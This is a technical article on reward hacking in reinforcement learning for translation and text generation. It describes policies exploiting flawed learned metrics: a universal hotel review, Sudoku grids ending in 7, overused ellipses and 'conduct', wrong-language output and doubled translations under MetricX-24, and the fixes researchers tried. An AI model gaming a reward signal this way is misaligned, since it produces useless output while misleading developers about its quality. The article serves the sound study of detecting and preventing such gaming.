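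The collapse faded as the share of the likelihood loss grew. The best results came with $\lambda$ at 0.4 and 0.6, where BLEU, BERTScore and BARTScore stayed stable and the metrics trained on human ratings rose. Yan and colleagues found that the model trained by MRT alone, before it collapsed, had larger gains on BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, but its BLEU and BERTScore had already dropped. The mixture therefore gave up some of these gains for stability. Edunov and colleagues had already used a weighted mixture in 2017, with BLEU as the reward. They had also tried a stricter rule, which applies the metric only to sentences on which the model's likelihood loss is no worse than before.

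The second remedy adds another metric to the reward. In the collapsed model, BERTScore had fallen below zero. If the hotel review scores 0.86 on BLEURT and 0 on BERTScore, its average is 0.43, well below that of a translation that scores 0.80 on both. Training on BLEURT and BERTScore together kept BLEU and BERTScore close to their starting values and clearly raised COMET and UniTE. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%, or 7 points on a 100-point scale, without lowering the older metrics. UniTE is the more informative of those two scores, because COMET was part of the reward. Training on COMET alone had raised UniTE by about 10% but lowered BLEU by 14.79%.

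The approach has stayed in use, and *RIVAL* (2025) lists a later translation system whose reward combines a learned metric with a fixed rule.

To check that the hotel review had gone, Yan and colleagues computed the entropy of the output. If sentence $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the test translations, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The entropy is 0 when every output is the same and highest when all of them differ, which for 3,003 sentences gives $\log_2 3003 \approx 11.55$. The human references score 11.55, so all but at most a handful are distinct. Both combined rewards also gave 11.55, while BLEURT alone gave 6.58, the same entropy as about 96 sentences used equally often. The two hotel reviews account for only part of the drop. If the other 1,928 outputs had all been different, the entropy would have been about 8.3, so many of those were repeats too.

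The entropy does not measure translation quality. A model that produced a different wrong translation for every source would also reach 11.55, and so would one that added the same suffix to every correct translation. For the combined rewards, the rise in the held-out metrics is better evidence of quality.

### Flaws that the metrics share

Held-out metrics exposed the weaknesses of BLEURT and BARTScore by disagreeing with them. Yan and colleagues report that metrics built on the same pre-trained language model tend to agree more. Across the training runs, COMET and UniTE, both built on XLM-RoBERTa, moved closely together, and so did BLEURT and BERTScore, which the paper lists as BERT-based. The correlation between BLEURT and BERTScore was still 0.82 for translation out of English.

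A shared pre-trained model may not be the reason these metrics agree. The version of BLEURT in the study builds on RemBERT, a multilingual relative of BERT. The documentation of *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the usual software for BERTScore, gives RoBERTa as the default for English and versions of BERT for other languages. In English, then, BLEURT and BERTScore may have had no pre-trained model in common. COMET and UniTE also share a design and learn from human ratings, which could make them agree whatever pre-trained model they use. Training to maximise BARTScore sharply lowered both BLEURT and BERTScore in five translation directions, and a shared drop like that would raise the correlation between almost any two metrics.

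BERTScore and BLEURT were supposed to be alike, and they agree in ordinary conditions. The hotel review was still detectable because BERTScore fell by 107% while BLEURT rose by 15%.

But the method can only find a flaw if some other metric lacks it, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. If every metric overrated the same bad text, all the scores would rise together and the run would look like a success. The clean runs on COMET and UniTE therefore can't rule out a flaw the two share, since each is the metric most likely to confirm the other's gains. One plausible shared flaw is overrating output in the wrong language. COMET and its relatives score such output generously, and in *Mending the Holes* (2026) a model trained only on quality estimation drifted into the wrong language.

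Yan and colleagues also concede that beam search may have affected the results. It returns only text to which the model assigns high probability, so the 12 candidates were unlikely to include a bad sentence that COMET overrates but the model rarely produces. Random sampling gives a more varied set and might have included such a sentence.

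## Why does a metric that passes its own test fail as a reward?

BLEURT's agreement with human ratings did not show that training on it could fail. Pang and colleagues investigated how a metric can do well on its own test and still fail as a reward. They planted flaws in some metrics, then looked for the same kinds of flaw in metrics trained on real human ratings. They describe three causes: wrong labels in the metric's training data, a feature that happens to accompany good ratings in that data, and kinds of text missing from it.

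Their artificial task turns Sudoku into text generation. A valid grid has nine rows of nine digits, with no digit repeated in any row, column or 3×3 box. The policy reads the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid, row by row, and writes the rest. The metric is a small classifier trained on valid and invalid grids, and the reward is the probability it gives that the finished grid is valid. A short program can check any grid exactly, so the researchers always knew the true quality of the outputs.

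### Wrong labels with something in common

Annotators sometimes misjudge a whole type of text, for instance by marking every long paragraph as persuasive. To imitate this, Pang and colleagues gave the metric a million grids, half labelled valid and half labelled invalid, but included 500 invalid grids in the half labelled valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid in the data did.

The metric matched the labels on 99.3% of the 50,000 test grids, but it accepted all 1,000 of the full-length invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers gave it.

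Test accuracy could not have exposed this flaw, because the test labels came from the same faulty source as the training labels. The planted grids make up 0.05% of the data, or about 25 of the 50,000 test grids, and accepting them counted as correct. A program that applied the rules of Sudoku would have rejected them and scored lower. Even if those 25 grids had been labeled correctly, accepting them all would have lowered accuracy only from 99.3% to 99.25%, little more than the chance variation in a test of that size.

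A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid completed 74.7% of test grids correctly. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to a model trained this way. The average reward rose above 0.8 and the share of outputs ending in 7 settled at around 85%, but the share of valid outputs stayed below 15% throughout. With a trustworthy metric, a reward of 0.85 would have meant that about 85% of the grids were valid. A correct answer can require up to 45 digits, while ending in 7 takes only one, so exploiting the flaw was much easier to learn than the task.

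### A feature that happens to go with good ratings

A metric can learn the wrong lesson even when every label is correct. In another version of the task, the training data consisted of 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 randomly sampled invalid ones. The last nine digits of a valid grid form a complete row, so they never contain a repeat. Nine random digits nearly always do, because the chance that they are all different is only

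$$\frac{9!}{9^9} = \frac{362{,}880}{387{,}420{,}489} \approx 0.09\%$$

A metric could therefore classify about 99.95% of the data correctly by checking the last nine cells for repeats and ignoring the other 72. The actual metric reached 99.9%. The table shows what the policy wrote during the first 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Output | Number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 9,638 | 0.999 |
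| Invalid, no repeat in the last nine digits | 123,645 | 0.983 |
| Invalid, with a repeat in the last nine digits | 13,053 | 0.670 |

The reward averaged about 0.96 over all these outputs, although only 6.6% of them were valid. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the missing repeats, but the last row suggests another cause as well. Its 13,053 grids averaged 0.67, whereas a metric that relied on repeats alone would have scored them near zero. The metric's only training examples of failure were random digits, and the policy's mistakes probably looked much more like valid grids than those examples did.

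In a real case, the researchers trained a metric on Chinese-to-English translations in which experts had marked up to five of the worst errors. The metric scored each token by whether it lay outside the marked errors, and the total reward was the sum of these scores. The experts had left 98.3% of ellipses ("...") unmarked, so each extra ellipsis added nearly a full point whether or not the sentence needed it. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. BLEU, which was not part of the reward, was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and at most 21.0 in every run afterwards.

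In another run the policy overused the word "conduct", which makes up 0.01% of the tokens in the metric's data and was unmarked about 95% of the time. Translating a sentence about 66 countries reporting evidence of Zika transmission, it wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". A third run favoured "in accordance with". A rate of 95% may not be unusual, since experts could mark only five errors per translation and so must have left most words unmarked. That would explain why the favoured phrase changed from run to run, as many tokens are rarely marked as errors and the policy settles on whichever it happens to find. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning one phrase would only lead the policy to overuse another.

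Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, the signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

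The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks the model's own outputs then carried the habit into later training data. It removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The goblin mentions were mostly harmless, and OpenAI did not say whether the signal came from a trained reward model or a prompted judge. Still, the case closely resembles "conduct", because the reward was supposed to measure playfulness, but a few words common in playful writing raised it on their own.

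Checking a metric's explanations as well as its verdicts might reveal such accidents earlier. *R-Align* (2026) examined reward models that write an explanation before choosing between two answers, and counted how often a correct choice came with an unsound explanation. The rate was 37–62% for one model and 20–40% for another, depending on the benchmark. A benchmark that counts only correct choices would miss this problem. The figures are only a rough guide, because another language model judged the explanations and a written explanation may not be what produced the choice.

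### Kinds of text missing from the data

In the last Sudoku experiment, every grid in the metric's data ended in 1. The labels were correct and the metric was 96.5% accurate on its test set. It wrongly accepted only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 ending in other digits. After reinforcement learning, the reward was above 0.8 but fewer than 10% of the policy's grids were valid. By symmetry, only one valid grid in nine ends in 1, so the data left out most of the grids a policy might reasonably write.

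The same problem occurred in summarisation. The task was to write a summary of a cluster of news articles that was faithful to every article, and the reward came from a classifier that judges faithfulness with 79% accuracy. The shortest summary in the classifier's data was seven tokens long. After training, more than 90% of the policy's summaries were two tokens or fewer.

A two-token summary can hardly contradict an article, so the classifier was arguably right to call it faithful. The failure therefore has two causes. Nobody had shown the classifier that such summaries are unacceptable, and a summary can be faithful without containing any information. The one-line biology abstracts failed for the second reason. More data would have helped here only if the annotators had also rated usefulness.

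Pang and colleagues trained a German-to-English model with a small version of BLEURT as the reward, and its BLEURT score on the test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5. But its translations of source sentences longer than 180 tokens grew more and more repetitive as training went on, even with a strong KL penalty. BLEURT's training data contained hardly any long or repetitive text. Of its 247,157 translations, only 58 had more than 40% repeated three-word sequences, and about 25 were longer than 180 tokens.

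On these long sentences, BLEURT gave an average of 42.7 to highly repetitive translations and 42.3 to those with little repetition, so it failed to penalise repetition. But a gap of 0.4 points is a very weak incentive to repeat, and something else that BLEURT overrated in long translations may have caused the repetition. The damage was limited to a small group of sentences, unlike the damage from the universal hotel review. Missing data could explain the hotel review failure too, because hotel reviews differ from the news translations in BLEURT's ratings.

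### Why the average is the wrong guarantee

In all of these cases the metric's test accuracy was an average over a fixed collection of texts, and training changed the collection. Sort the texts into kinds, and let $e_g$ be the metric's error rate on texts of kind $g$. If that kind makes up a share $q_g$ of the test data and a share $p_g$ of the policy's outputs, then

$$\text{error on the test} = \sum_g q_g e_g, \qquad \text{error during training} = \sum_g p_g e_g$$

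A test measures only the first sum. Reinforcement learning increases $p_g$ for the kinds of text that score highest, and a text can score highly because it is good or because the metric overrates it. When overrated text is easier to write than good text, training shifts the policy toward text the metric overrates. The table applies this to the grids ending in 7. For simplicity, it assumes that all the policy's grids ending in 7 were invalid and that the metric's error rate on other grids stayed the same.

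| Grid | Metric's error rate | Share of test data | Share of policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in 7 | 100% | 0.05% | 85% |
| Ends in another digit | 0.7% | 99.95% | 15% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **0.75%** | **85%** |

A larger test of the same kind would not help. With ten times as many grids, about 250 would end in 7, but they would still be 0.05% of the total. To find the flaw, someone has to suspect grids ending in 7 and test them separately, or collect new human ratings of what the policy currently writes.

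Even without a planted flaw, a checker's accuracy can fall as the texts it checks improve. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of automatic rewards for tasks such as maths and programming. In one study, a checker that works without a reference rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a strong one. They caution that nobody has directly measured how much tests on fixed outputs understate the problem during reinforcement learning.

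A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can also train a policy slowly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks answers, while training depends on the size of the gaps between their scores. Suppose a policy writes a good answer and a worse one equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both are fully accurate, but the variance of the reward is 0.16 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. The paper proves a lower bound on training time that grows as the inverse cube root of this variance, so the bound is about 12 times as high for the second model.

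Developers usually rescale rewards, which removes a difference in scale that is the same on every prompt. Rescaling can't help a reward model that separates the answers in a benchmark well but gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the current policy writes. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that a less accurate reward with more variance sometimes improved the policy more than the true reward did.

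### Can an imperfect reward be safe?

A natural hope is to find a metric that leaves things out but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examined whether such a metric can exist. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its average reward on the metric. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

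$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that a move from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the metric and lowers the true quality. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

This condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose a sentence has three possible translations, and a metric ranks them in the right order:

| What the policy writes | True quality | Metric |
|---|---|---|
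| Always the good translation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always the fair one | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Always the bad one | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The good one 55% of the time, otherwise the bad one | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The metric ranks every pair of translations correctly, but it scores the gamble in the last row above the fair translation, and readers would not prefer the gamble. In a one-step choice like this, the metric ranks all policies the same way as true quality only if it equals true quality multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant.

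Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy in the set can shift its probabilities a little in any direction without leaving it. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, either they order all its policies identically or at least one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. The theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies and also the set of policies that come close to the best possible reward, so ignoring bad policies doesn't avoid the problem.

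The result changes for a finite list of policies. If the policy must always write the good, the fair or the bad translation, a metric that scores the first two equally is unhackable, because it misses a difference in quality but never ranks a worse translation above a better one. The paper's second theorem is that a useful unhackable metric of this kind always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs an extra condition: the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on a single line. With only two possible translations, for example, each policy is described by its probability of writing the first one, and a metric can only agree completely with true quality, disagree completely or be trivial. Pang and colleagues summarise the theory as showing that no interesting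 unhackable pair exists, which leaves out the finite case.

It is also unclear how well the first theorem applies to a real text generator. It assumes a finite set of situations and a policy that can assign any probabilities in each of them. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are possible sentence beginnings, so the set of policies it can represent contains no open set. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable metric and one that does not. The theorem is a good reason to expect any imperfect metric to be hackable, but it does not prove this for a particular network.

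More importantly, "hackable" means only that hacking is possible. The theorems give neither the probability that training will find a harmful policy nor a limit on how much harm it would do. In the translation example, the loss is 0.05, and a policy that fully maximised the metric would always write the good translation. The definition also counts cases that hardly matter, such as policies with excellent true quality that the metric scores poorly. The paper notes that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and cites an experimental study in which deliberately faulty rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

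Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a narrower definition, described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). Under this definition, the metric must correlate with the true reward on the outputs of some reference policy, and hacking occurs only if the policy that scores best on the metric earns less true reward than the reference policy. The translation metric would pass, because the policy that scores best on it also earns the most true reward. The definition is meant to capture the kind of damage seen in the Sudoku policy, whose share of valid grids fell from about 75% to under 15%.

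### Small models and what larger ones do

Pang and colleagues chose their settings to make the failures visible. The Sudoku policy has 43,000 parameters, and the translation models have 39.5 and 82.6 million. For the experiments with a planted flaw, the researchers picked the KL weight that gave the highest reward, which favours exploitation. They say they wanted to show that reward gaming exists in text generation, not how often it happens, so their experiments can't be used to estimate how likely a new metric is to fail.

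*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the mislabelled 7s on models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. The models learned to add and subtract decimal numbers, and a program rewarded correct answers. The researchers then deliberately made the program faulty, for instance by having it accept any answer that contained a certain word.

When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and mostly kept their correct working, but their accuracy stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. In figures collected by Gupta and Joshi, 85.6% of answers were correct without the fault, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". So the harm depends on the kind of text that accompanies the trigger. The models collapsed even when the program initially accepted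 very few wrong answers.

Random errors did much less damage. If the program accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, both at random, the average reward is $\rho^+$ for a wrong answer and $1-\rho^-$ for a correct one. With both rates at 20%, wrong answers get 0.2 on average and correct ones 0.8. The gap is smaller than it would be without errors, but correct answers still get the higher reward, and no change in wording can exploit random errors. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, random errors mostly delayed learning. The same was true when the program wrongly rejected correct answers in one common format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

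Other studies agree only in part. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that training on code tolerates moderate noise, but it drew new errors each time and states that it did not model persistent blind spots. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels on maths and science, while a Llama model, and Qwen on graph problems, got worse at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, with no safe level. Gupta and Joshi note that the wrong labels in that study were the model's own wrong answers, which a model is especially likely to produce again. They conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. This fits most of these results but doesn't explain why one model tolerates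 much more random noise than another.

These larger experiments used programs that check a final answer, so they support the general mechanism better than they support any claim about learned metrics. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of learned metrics, with a mathematical analysis and experiments on preference reward models. It shows that a wrong score has little effect if the starting policy almost never writes the text in question. However, the largest starting probability for which this is guaranteed shrinks exponentially with the length of training. In the Sudoku experiment, a policy that imitates the data would end about one grid in a thousand in 7, and that was enough for the wrong score to affect training.

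In Shang and colleagues' analysis, some errors helped training. A policy that often writes mediocre text can get stuck there, and a metric that scores such text too low helps it move on. They used these distinctions to design versions of ranking accuracy that count harmful errors more heavily. These usually predicted the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

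## Do current metrics still fail when large language models are trained on them?

The problem persists with newer metrics and larger language models. In *Mending the Holes* (March 2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to maximise MetricX-24 alone, and the model almost stopped writing in the requested language. This happened even though MetricX-24's developers had trained the metric to recognise several known kinds of bad translation.

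The researchers wanted to improve translation for languages with few human translations to learn from, so they used quality estimation. They took 254,000 source sentences from news text, covering 1,016 directions (pairs of a source and a target language). They picked directions in which the model was weak but not hopeless, with an spBLEU between 1 and 20. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces instead of whole words, which makes it usable across many languages.

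### Scoring outputs against one another

The training algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The older PPO algorithm needs a second network to predict how much reward a prompt usually earns. GRPO drops that network. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward $r_k$ with the rest of the group:

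$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. As in minimum risk training, outputs with a positive advantage $A_k$ become more probable and the others less probable. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change an output's probability, and most versions keep the KL penalty.

Suppose the policy writes four translations of a sentence, one of them in the wrong language, and MetricX-24 gives these made-up scores on its scale from −25 to 0:

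| Output | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Good translation | −3.0 | 0.00 |
| Slightly worse translation | −3.2 | −0.53 |
| Worse translation | −3.4 | −1.07 |
| Translation into the wrong language | −2.4 | +1.60 |

The update favours the wrong language and does not reinforce the good translation. The size of the metric's error hardly matters, because dividing by $s$ removes the scale. If all the gaps were a hundredth as large, the advantages would be the same.

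This can happen only if the group contains a wrong-language output. Yan and colleagues' beam search would seldom have produced one, but the 2026 study randomly sampled eight outputs per prompt from a model that already wrote in the wrong language in 7.67% of test translations. If every sampled output had that chance, about 47% of the groups would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because such mistakes cluster in the languages a model is weakest in.

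### What the models wrote

The trained models produced several kinds of text that MetricX-24 scored well when it had no reference.

Some models translated into the wrong language. Asked to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese, one produced a Korean translation that scored −2.36 on MetricX-24 and 97.90 out of 100 on xCOMET. Others paraphrased the source without translating it. An English paraphrase of a sentence about a doorbell company scored −0.66 on MetricX-24, close to perfect. Some translations added content. A Spanish one added a sentence about antibiotics after a statement about drug-resistant tuberculosis and scored −3.11. The models also left content out.

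The paper reports no scores for good translations of these sentences, so the examples alone don't show that MetricX-24 ranks the failures higher. They do suggest how much a reference helps, because a plain copy of the source averaged about −12.5 when Tan and colleagues had given MetricX-24 a reference.

In one failure, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, learned to write its translation, add a label meaning "Chinese translation", and write the translation again. It did this in 100% of its outputs. MetricX-24 and xCOMET read their inputs as one joined text, in which a reference may follow the translation. The researchers think the metrics treated the second copy as a reference, which matched the first copy perfectly.

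That is surprising, because MetricX-24 had scored a single translation above a doubled one in 99% of its developers' test pairs. The label between the copies may explain the difference, since it makes the second copy look more like a separate input. The two 8-billion-parameter models in the study, Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B, never learned to double their translations this way. The paper doesn't explain why, but larger models may be less likely to write a translation twice.

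### How far the large model drifted

The main experiment used LLaMAX3-8B, a version of Llama 3 adapted to about 100 languages. The researchers trained it on three versions of the reward and tested it on 1,414 translation directions, each to or from one of seven languages (English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili). The human reference translations averaged 62 tokens.

| Reward | Wrong language | Mean length (tokens) | spBLEU, from the seven languages | spBLEU, into the seven languages | xCOMET, from | xCOMET, into |
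|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 18.81 | 65.73 | 69.46 |
| MetricX-24 only | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 3.27 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| MetricX-24 and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 13.71 | 70.84 | 72.95 |
| MetricX-24, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 20.87 | 70.25 | 72.43 |

When MetricX-24 was the only reward, the model was useless for translation. Its average xCOMET score fell to nearly zero, mostly because the researchers assigned the minimum score to any output in the wrong language. Unless xCOMET and output language were measured on different test sentences, the 7.57% of outputs in the right language must also have been very poor, because decent translations would have raised the average to several points.

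The change of language could explain much of the drop in length, which the researchers interpreted as missing content. Tokenizers split some languages into far more pieces than others. The researchers limited their training sentences to 10 to 50 tokens for English and 50 to 250 for Bengali. A model that answers in English when asked for Bengali will produce far fewer tokens even if it leaves nothing out.

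### A language check and a word count

Their repair, called WALAR, adds two checks to the reward for a translation $y$ of a source $x$:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ \text{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\,F_1(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first check is the language detector that Zouhar and colleagues had recommended for evaluation. Output in the wrong language gets the worst score on MetricX's scale, however good the translation is.

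The second check looks for missing and added content. A multilingual model turns every token into a vector, and software pairs source and output tokens whose vectors are similar in context. If there are $a$ pairs, $m$ source tokens and $n$ output tokens, then precision is $a/n$ and recall is $a/m$. Their combination simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{m+n}$$

Padding increases $n$ without adding pairs, and omission removes pairs. Suppose a source has 10 tokens and a padded translation has 16, with 8 pairs. The $F_1$ is $16/26 \approx 0.615$, so with a MetricX score of −3 the reward is $-3 + 12.3 = 9.3$. An unpadded translation of 10 tokens with the same 8 pairs has an $F_1$ of 0.8. With a slightly lower MetricX score of −3.5, its reward is $-3.5 + 16 = 12.5$. MetricX alone would have scored the padded version higher.

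A model could also raise its reward by copying source words into the translation, because word alignment matches a copied word to itself. The ordinary language detector often missed these mixtures, so the researchers added a second tool that finds the foreign segments and removes them before the alignment is scored.

The formula may also reward repetition, because it counts pairs and lets a source word pair with two copies of its translation. If the tight translation appeared twice, the 8 pairs could become 16, and the $F_1$ would be $32/30$, which is more than 1. The trained model's translations did not grow longer, so either the software counts each word once or MetricX's penalty for doubled text outweighed the gain.

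As the table shows, the language check cut wrong-language output to 3.96%, below its level before training. This result is partly circular, because the researchers used the same language detector to reward the model and to measure its output. With that check alone, xCOMET rose above its starting value, but spBLEU fell by 3 to 5 points and translations stayed too long. Adding word alignment brought the length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU above its starting value, while xCOMET fell by only about half a point.

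### How heavily to weight the word count

The weight of 20 on word alignment was a compromise. The researchers also tried five other weights and scored the results on separate validation sentences:

| Weight on word alignment | spBLEU | MetricX-24 | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 15 | 19.55 | −5.15 | 72.85 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
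| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

An alignment weight of 5 gave 80% of the gain in spBLEU that a weight of 20 did, without lowering xCOMET. The researchers chose 20 because spBLEU does not depend on a learned model, while their training could inflate the learned metrics. That is a sensible reason to distrust MetricX, but choosing 20 on this basis relies heavily on word overlap. A heavy weight on alignment probably favours word-for-word translation, since a freely translated idiom has fewer words that match the source.

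Native speakers and a judge model outside the reward provide the best evidence that WALAR improved the translations. The speakers compared translations from LLaMAX3-8B before and after training, in random order. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24%, and called 34% ties. From English to Kannada, they preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and called 39% ties. The average grade from Gemini 3 Flash, a language-model judge that also had the reference translation, rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100. Both comparisons are between the untrained model and the model trained on the complete reward, so the evidence for word alignment itself comes from spBLEU and length.

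Part of the gain didn't require reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 32 translations per sentence, kept the one with the highest WALAR reward and trained the model to imitate it. This raised average spBLEU over all the test directions from 17.27 to 18.82, while reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 19.49. NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model with only 1.3 billion parameters, scored 24.32.

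### When one part of the reward drowns out another

Adding checks to a reward does not guarantee that training responds to all of them. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that GRPO favours whichever part of a summed reward varies most within a group. If the parts are independent, the correlation between part $i$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that part and $\sigma$ that of the total. With two parts whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the total's is $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$. The advantage then correlates at 0.98 with the second part and only 0.20 with the first.

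Researchers trained three language models of about 3 billion parameters to translate from English into Japanese, with BLEURT plus a readability score as the reward. The readability score varied more than BLEURT. The Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese. One of its outputs was a short English sentence that scored 0.99 on readability and still got 0.57 from BLEURT. On the test set, Llama's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, which judged accuracy and readability together, preferred the trained model's output to the original model's in only 35.6% of comparisons.

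The same reward harmed the other two models less. The judge preferred the trained version of Qwen 53% of the time and the trained version of Sarashina, a Japanese model, 66% of the time. This may be because the two models rarely answered in English before training, so GRPO had few English outputs to reinforce.

Their fix is to standardise each part of the reward within the group before adding the parts:

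$$A_k = \sum_i \frac{r_{i,k} - \bar r_i}{s_i}$$

Two independent parts then each correlate at 0.71 with the advantage. With this change, the judge preferred the trained Llama model in 68.8% of comparisons, and BLEURT recovered to 0.66. Readability rose only to 0.69, so most of the earlier readability gain had come from text that was useless as a translation.

The same arithmetic applies to the language check in WALAR. Suppose the four translations in the first example all have an $F_1$ of 0.8, and the detector flags the one in the wrong language. The rewards become 13.0, 12.8, 12.6 and −25, and the advantages 0.59, 0.58, 0.57 and −1.73. The policy learns to avoid the wrong language, but it learns almost nothing from that group about which of the other three is best. Smaller differences in reward affect the advantages again once all the outputs are in the right language.

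*GRRM* (2026) instead changes the reward model so that it reads all the translations in a group together and ranks them, because models that score one translation at a time often miss small differences. The paper reports less reward hacking as a result, but notes that the best of a uniformly poor group may still get a high reward. Plain GRPO has the same weakness, since some output nearly always scores above its group's average.

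### BLEU as a counterweight

When reference translations exist, adding BLEU to the reward is a simple safeguard. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to write out its reasoning and then a translation. They compared five rewards, including COMET, CometKiwi and combinations of each with BLEU. When a learned metric was the reward's only measure of quality, its score rose while BLEU fell quickly. They say the model had begun to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source.

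The evidence for that explanation is weak. Ye and colleagues don't count the paraphrases or copies, and people did not rate the outputs. The fall in BLEU could partly reflect harmless rewording, as it did for some of the models that Yan and colleagues trained on COMET. The caption to the training curves also describes translation quality as improving under every reward, which is hard to reconcile with a collapse in BLEU.

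The paper's final reward adds BLEU and COMET, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and includes a penalty for repeated text in the reasoning and a fixed penalty for breaking the output format. When the model was trained on this reward, BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi all rose together. BLEU probably influences the reward more than COMET does, despite their equal weights, because it tends to vary more between translations of the same sentence. The paper's main quality score averages the same three metrics. This score is a weak check on hacking because BLEU and COMET were in the reward and CometKiwi is closely related to COMET.

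When the researchers skipped an initial stage of training on worked examples, the model's reasoning collapsed in a different way. Three stock sentences, including a promise to identify the key phrases, made up about 73% of its reasoning when translating from Chinese to English. The reward scored only the translation and the format, so the model gained nothing by tailoring its reasoning to the sentence. Its translations were still better than the original model's on the combined score.

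### A case with little hacking

The clearest contrast with LLaMAX3's collapse comes from another study that trained without references, *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, May 2026). It applied GRPO to NLLB-200 at 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The reward was the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE, a model that places sentences from different languages in one vector space and measures how similar they are. Training used about 1,000 English sentences for each of 13 target languages.

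The character-overlap score chrF++, which was not in the reward, rose for all 13 languages at both sizes. The gains ranged from 0.08 points for Arabic to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese. Large-scale translation into the wrong language would have lowered chrF++.

The second metric, LaBSE, helped where CometKiwi's scores barely tracked translation quality. To test this, the researchers ranked six versions of each sentence from the human translation down to nonsense. A perfect metric's scores would correlate with the ranks at −1. For Tibetan, the correlation was −0.12 for CometKiwi, −0.89 for LaBSE and −0.87 for the average of the two. Across four languages, the two metrics' scores for ordinary translations correlated at 0.53, so they often disagreed.

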